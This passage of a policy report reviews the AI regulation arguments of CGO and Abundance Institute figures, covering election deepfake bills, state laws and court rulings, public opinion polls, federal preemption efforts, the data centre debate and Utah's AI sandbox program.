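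The objection about truthful ads is serious, but Chilson overstated the bill's reach when he said it could chill every American's AI-generated political content. The bill concerned media about candidates for federal office, and it exempted satire and parody. The word "fundamentally" would also have protected much ordinary editing. His question about why the bill covered only AI is harder to answer, since a skilled editor can mislead voters without AI.

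Chilson preferred technology-neutral law, meaning rules that address a harm whatever tool caused it. His model was the FTC's standard for commercial advertising, under which an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The agency has used this test since before the web existed. But Chilson acknowledged that applying it to political ads would be unconstitutional, so his main legal remedy for those was defamation suits. He pointed to Fox News's $787 million settlement with the voting-machine company Dominion.

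That case also shows the limits of the remedy. Fox settled in April 2023, well over two years after the election. Another limit is that defamation law protects reputations, and a fake message giving the wrong election date may not damage anyone's.

For the longer term, Chilson proposed that Congress set up a permanent source of technical expertise on AI, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. The experts would advise agencies that already regulate particular sectors, such as health or transport, but not regulate anything themselves. This partly addresses his complaint in May that the government was too ignorant to act. The experts could also help Congress find gaps in the law, though they could not fill them.

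### The case for new election rules

Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), told the same hearing that existing law was not enough. He led the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules. The federal ban on fraudulently speaking in another candidate's name applied mainly to candidates and their agents, so it did not cover many of the people who might make deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Potter asked Congress to strengthen the FEC's powers against fraud, ban the use of AI to deceive voters, and extend disclosure rules to AI-generated content.

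Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, was more concerned with voters than with candidates. She warned that AI would make it easier to aim false information at Black voters and other communities that disinformation campaigns had targeted before.

Chilson thought that distributing a lie was usually harder than making one, and that generative AI did little to change this. People have long been able to send deceptive text messages without it. His point is more convincing for a crude falsehood sent to everyone than for messages written separately for thousands of small groups, because the work of writing so many versions used to be an obstacle.

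Neither bill became law. The Rules Committee approved an amended S.2770 in May 2024, but the full Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. S.1596 never left the committee. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new AI rules and instead confirmed that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This resembled Chilson's approach but left open the gap Potter had described.

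### Elections and court rulings since 2024

The 2024 elections mostly supported Chilson's prediction that AI would have little effect on results. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) found no deceptive intent in half of the cases. In the other half, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. They also said there was too little data on how such content affects voters, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

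In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged robocalls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Technology-neutral law worked in this case, but only after the vote. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed within weeks that an existing law on robocalls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

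More recent experiments are less comforting. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than earlier studies had found for video ads. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign would first have to persuade people to start the conversation. Still, neither of the 2023 bills was designed for persuasive chatbots, which pose a different danger from fake videos.

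Many states passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. A 2023 Michigan law requires campaigns to clearly disclose when they have used AI to create an ad, and it prohibits deepfakes without a disclosure in the 90 days before an election, according to a caption in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*. California went further in 2024, but a federal judge struck down two of its laws in August 2025. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, which conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted people from distributing such content, which the judge held violated the First Amendment. In Minnesota, a judge refused to suspend a similar law in January 2025, mainly because one challenger lacked standing and the other had waited too long to sue.

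The California rulings support Chilson's warning that broad bans would restrict protected speech. They do not settle whether courts would uphold a narrower rule, such as one limited to knowingly false information about how or when to vote.

### What CGO's polls found

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *CGO Tech Poll* (2023) asked 1,000 adults whether they agreed with three statements about AI policy. The polling company YouGov ran the survey online from 8 to 16 August and weighted the answers to represent US adults. The margin of error was ±3.44 percentage points.

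| Statement (shortened) | Completely agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree | Completely disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companies should be responsible for false or inaccurate answers | 42.9% | 31.1% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| A government agency must ensure cutting-edge AI is safe before private firms use it | 41.5% | 28.9% | 8.1% | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| Only universities and government-funded bodies should do cutting-edge AI research | 11.4% | 28.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 24.5% |

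Seventy per cent of respondents wanted a government safety check before companies used the most advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of the permissionless innovation CGO scholars favour. Support was 79 per cent among Democrats and 69 per cent among Republicans. People were much less sure about taking research away from private companies, with 39 per cent in favour and 36 per cent against.

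To its credit, the centre plainly acknowledged in its summary, *Tech Poll*, that Americans "largely support greater regulation of AI", but added that they were unsure which technologies use it. It put the uncertain share at a third or more for every technology, a slight exaggeration, since the share was 31.5 per cent for chess programs and 33 per cent for search engines. Uncertainty was highest for digital camera filters, at 45.4 per cent. This gives some support to Chilson's argument about labels, since many voters would not know what "made with AI" included.

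The poll also asked people to rank five concerns. Job loss came first for 34.4 per cent, national security for 23.3 per cent, transparency for 20.4 per cent, "killer computers" for 11.5 per cent and bias for 10.4 per cent. Nearly half put killer computers last. That wording makes the risk of losing control of AI sound like science fiction, so the result is weak evidence of what people would think of a more sober description. Among possible benefits, innovation came first for 38.9 per cent and efficiency for 25.4 per cent.

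The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *CGO Abundance Poll* (2023) had also covered jobs. It surveyed 1,000 adults from 23 to 28 June, with a margin of error of 3.51 points. Most respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI would displace workers in general, yet most were "not worried at all" about their own jobs. Forty-eight per cent thought AI was at least somewhat important to the country's economic future, and about a fifth were unsure. More people than in 2022 wanted the government to favour safety over innovation.

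The August question about safety checks probably overstated support for regulation, because it did not mention any drawback. Gallup's spring 2025 question did mention one. Eighty per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Public support does not show that a particular rule would work.

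## Where its AI staff went, and AI policy in Washington and Utah since 2024

### The Abundance Institute

Koopman, CGO's executive director, left to found the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes new technologies, starting with AI and energy. A LinkedIn profile of the institute gives 2024 as its founding year. On 27 March 2024, Chilson and a colleague filed a comment in its name on AI models with openly available weights. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, Koopman said he had asked himself whether to keep observing problems in technology policy or fix them, and that "several of us" had chosen to fix them.

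Koopman is chief executive of the Abundance Institute, according to a staff list from the institute, and four CGO colleagues went with him. Dourado is chief economist, Chilson is head of AI policy, and Barkley is director of public policy. Parker Jeppesen, who had handled CGO's communications, runs public affairs.

The institute's donors are mostly unknown, because American charities do not have to name them. Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles tax filings, puts the institute's 2024 revenue at $7.10 million, almost as much as CGO received in 2023, before CGO's revenue collapsed. Much of CGO's support appears to have followed its staff, but similar totals do not prove that the same donors gave to both.

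The Charles Koch Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2024) lists $2.5 million for Utah State University and $500,000 for CGO, but nothing for the Abundance Institute. The CGO grant exceeds the centre's total reported revenue that year, perhaps because nonprofits often record a multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a database of influential people, calls the institute "Koch-backed". The foundation's return does not support that label, though other parts of the Koch network also make grants. The institute has at least a personal connection to the network. The LinkedIn profile lists Derek Johnson, executive director of Stand Together Trust, a Koch-network funder, without giving his role at the institute. Johnson previously sat on CGO's board.

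The institute announced a partnership with the University of Utah, not Utah State, in March 2025, according to Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025). The university offers credibility and access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles. The article describes the institute as independent and mentions CGO only as a place Koopman helped to launch, so the known link between the institute and CGO is their staff.

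Rinehart is now a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *William Rinehart*. AEI also receives Koch-network money. Stand Together Trust's *Form 990* (2025) records $1.33 million to AEI in 2024, but this was general operating support, so it is weak evidence about his work in particular.

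There is little to report about CGO's own AI work since the departures. The CGO profile *Landon Burt* describes a graduate fellow, due to finish in spring 2024, who was studying how regulation affects AI development. Another profile, *James Sheets*, describes an undergraduate in the technology programme and does not mention AI. Neither lists a finished paper on AI. The centre may have published other work on AI, but the best-documented AI arguments since 2024 come from its former staff.

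### The March 2025 plan

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. Chilson and Smith (2025) replied on behalf of the Abundance Institute in *Comment on Request for Information*, noting that the views were their own. Josh Smith leads the institute's energy policy. State legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills by the end of February, and Chilson and Smith's main worry was that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and let China take the lead.

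They asked for an executive order declaring that the country would have one regulatory regime for AI, and that it would be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". Several measures would put pressure on states that disagreed:

- Agencies would say when a state's AI rules made it ineligible for federal money, including semiconductor subsidies and the BEAD programme for rural broadband.
- Projects in states with friendlier rules would get faster federal permits.
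- Federal contractors would be exempt from state AI rules that hindered their contracts.
- The Justice Department would support private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with trade between states.

They also wanted Congress to pass a federal law that would override state law (preemption), and the White House to review the costs and benefits of every AI rule that federal agencies proposed. The review proposal extended the 2023 comment to the NTIA, which had drawn on the same 1993 order on regulatory analysis.

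The patchwork of state laws is a good argument for a single set of rules, because a developer can't easily train fifty versions of a model, so one large state can end up setting policy for the others. It is not an argument for few rules, since a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well. Chilson and Smith therefore needed a separate case for leniency, which rested mostly on the risk of losing to China. Their count of bills also overstates the problem, because most bills never become law.

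The pressure on states also raises legal problems. Agencies generally cannot attach conditions to grants without authority from Congress, and a state's chatbot law has little to do with whether its rural homes need broadband. In 2023, the Supreme Court made dormant commerce clause cases harder to win by upholding a California law on pork from pigs raised in other states.

The administration adopted much of this programme. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds and endorsed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Chilson and Smith had asked for both. They had also wanted the government to rename its AI Safety Institute the "AI Standards Institute", and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

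The match is close, but the administration received more than 10,000 comments, and others had made similar requests. Chilson and Smith themselves cited a February 2025 paper from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on the roles of Congress and the states. Their comment may have helped, but the resemblance alone is not enough to show that it did.

### Competition and liability

On 2 April 2025 Chilson argued before a House antitrust subcommittee, in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson 2025), that AI was already highly competitive and that overregulation was the main threat to that competition. Eleven developers had produced models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024. The largest cloud provider had only about 30 per cent of its market and was losing share. He said that compliance costs would hurt small firms most and that rules against open models would remove an important source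 of competition.

His evidence was better than the bare assertion in the 2023 comment, but uneven. He cited a chart of 2,011 AI and data companies, most of which do not train leading models. A thousand startups can compete fiercely while buying their computing power from the same three suppliers. Rinehart, his co-author in 2023, later drew attention to this in an appendix to his 2026 Senate testimony, explaining that every answer from an AI model uses costly hardware, which has "pushed the industry toward scale". A startup that rents computing power faces price spikes and shortages that a large cloud company can spread across its customers.

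Chilson asked Congress for six things, starting with preemption. The others were limits on developers' liability when third parties misuse a model, a safe harbour for developers who follow a few basic practices, a "right to compute", a clearer legal division between developers and deployers (companies that build models into products), and the release of more federal data for training. The right to compute would let government restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where it could show a compelling need.

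The liability proposals depart from the position Chilson and Rinehart took in 2023, when they relied on existing law, including product liability, to back up the market. Chilson now wanted Congress to narrow that law for AI developers alone, which is also not technology-neutral.

Chilson and Smith defended the change by arguing that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and that if it is liable for all of it, it will restrict the model too much or keep it off the market. Small and open-source developers would suffer most. This argument works well for deliberate misuse but less well for a flaw in the model itself. Suppose a flaw does $1 million of harm a year across a hundred deployers, and the developer could fix it for $100,000. Each deployer bears only $10,000 of the loss on average and cannot retrain the model. A large deployer might negotiate a repair, but many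 small ones might each wait for somebody else to pay. Liability gives the developer a direct reason to fix the flaw.

### The moratorium and what followed

Within weeks, in May 2025, the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was in line with the position of Chilson and Smith, who had already asked for legislation that "explicitly prohibits certain forms of state-level AI legislation". The Senate tied the moratorium to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

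Many state attorneys general and several Republican governors had objected. The moratorium would have suspended state protections without putting a federal standard in their place. Chilson's 2023 warning that a rule could be out of date within a month also applies to a ten-year ban on rules. Supporters could answer that Congress would have been free to legislate at any time, but the moratorium would have removed much of the pressure to do so.

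Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. The March comment had also proposed using federal funds as leverage, but it had asked the department only to support private lawsuits. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states have kept legislating. California's law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

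Federal policy has moved away from permissionless innovation in one important respect. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result licensing in practice.

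Chilson had opposed licences in 2023 partly because they would favour established companies. An informal system could be worse by that standard, since a new company can at least read a published licensing law to learn what it must do. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

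### The argument over data centres

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Koopman and Kevin Frazier replied in April, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, that such a halt amounted to pausing AI. Frazier is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute and leads a programme on AI law at the University of Texas.

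They treated the three years since the 2023 pause letter as an experiment in which AI development continued without a pause, models became far more capable, and "nothing fundamentally broke". They argued that people learn how to govern a technology by building and using it, so a freeze would also hold back safety research. They added that nobody, including the letter's signers, had proposed a workable system of governance that a pause would give time to set up.

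Three years without a catastrophe is some evidence against the most urgent predictions, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of one were 2 per cent a year, there would be a 94 per cent chance of getting through three years safely. The models of 2026 are also much more capable than those of 2023, so the earlier years may be a poor guide to the next few. The letter's signatories did propose measures, including a dedicated regulator, audits and liability for harm, though Koopman and Frazier could fairly call these impractical.

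They also wrote that AI systems had turned out to be "legible, testable, and constrained". The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that AI systems are becoming less legible, with leading models increasingly solving hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

The op-ed argues more persuasively that a halt to construction is a blunt remedy, which would affect computing for hospitals and weather forecasts as well as for the riskiest models. But it doesn't address the local effects that drive much of the opposition. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among them.

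No national pause has followed, and Sanders was still calling for one in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). The institute's side is doing worse locally, where voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026).

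### Rinehart's Senate testimony

Rinehart's more recent work is less focused on opposing regulation. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that AI often brings large gains on individual tasks but much smaller ones across whole firms. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by about 34 per cent among novices. A survey of 25,000 Danish workers found average time savings of 2.8 per cent and no measurable effect on pay or employment.

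Because the evidence was mixed, he asked Congress to plan for several possible futures and collect better data on how AI changes work. He also warned about AI agents in finance. If many banks use agents built on the same model, the agents may all react the same way to a market signal and make a crash worse. They can also act faster than people can supervise them.

These requests are sensible, but they do not match the warning. Labour statistics will not stop a market crash, and Rinehart proposed no safeguard for financial agents beyond preparation and monitoring. Waiting for data also has a downside for workers. He said the available evidence "simply doesn't support" fears of greater inequality, but acknowledged a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI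 Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. As its title indicates, the update also supports his view that there has been no general collapse in jobs. He did not ask for a particular bill, so the testimony's success cannot be judged by a vote.

### Utah's relief agreements

Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in 2024. The act made clear that a company cannot escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI, and it required some disclosures. It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange temporary relief from state rules. The process has five main steps:

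1. The office chooses topics to study. Under Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), it may consult agencies, companies, universities and other experts.
2. A company applies to test a product. It must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to limit those risks.
3. The company, the office and the agencies that enforce the relevant rules negotiate a written agreement. It can limit the number of users or the area covered, and it sets out safeguards.
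4. The agreement states the relief, such as time to correct a violation before a penalty, or a lower fine. All other state rules still apply, as does federal law.
5. The company runs the test and reports problems. The 2024 act allowed twelve months, with one possible extension of the same length. The office uses what it learns to recommend changes in the law.

The first agreement, in 2024, was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. It gave the company a chance to correct violations before the state penalised it. A later agreement lets Doctronic, a health company, use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the programme excludes controlled substances.

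Chilson and Smith cited the Utah programme as a model for their federal sandbox. The programme suits their belief in learning by doing, but it isn't permissionless, because a company has to ask officials for relief and a rival without an agreement must follow the ordinary rules. Chilson's warnings about regulatory capture therefore apply to it, especially if companies with good lawyers get the best terms. Publishing the agreements and turning successful relief into general law would reduce the risk of capture.

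Utah has also added rules specific to AI. A 2025 law requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, restricts advertising in them and bars companies from selling users' personal health information. Another law that year narrowed the disclosure duties of the 2024 act. The chatbot law is not technology-neutral, but it responds narrowly to a problem the office had already studied, so it is fairly close to what CGO's scholars said they would accept.

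Governor Spencer Cox has moved further from their position. In December 2025 he launched a "pro-human" AI initiative that combines job training with concern about AI's effects on children and relationships, and he has defended states' right to regulate AI. In 2026 a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring developers of the most capable models to publish safety and child protection plans. The White House opposed the bill, and it did not pass. The disagreement was among Republicans. Utah wanted to keep its powers, while the administration took much the same position on preemption as the Abundance Institute.

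### Evidence of direct influence in Utah

Koopman had the clearest official role. Cox appointed him to Utah's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission in 2021, while he was at CGO, according to Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. TEDAI's *Christopher Koopman*, a conference biography, says he later became the commission's chairman. The appointment gave him a recognised place in state technology policy, but the commission deals with how government handles personal data, so his role there is not evidence that he helped write the AI act.

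The University of Utah partnership is a more direct channel of influence. KSL's *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* reports that the two organisations will work with policymakers on barriers to new technology, and the university says the institute's staff regularly speak at state capitols. But the partnership began a year after the legislature passed the AI act, so it can only have affected later decisions. The documented borrowing on relief agreements was from Utah, which created its programme before Chilson and Smith recommended something similar to Washington.
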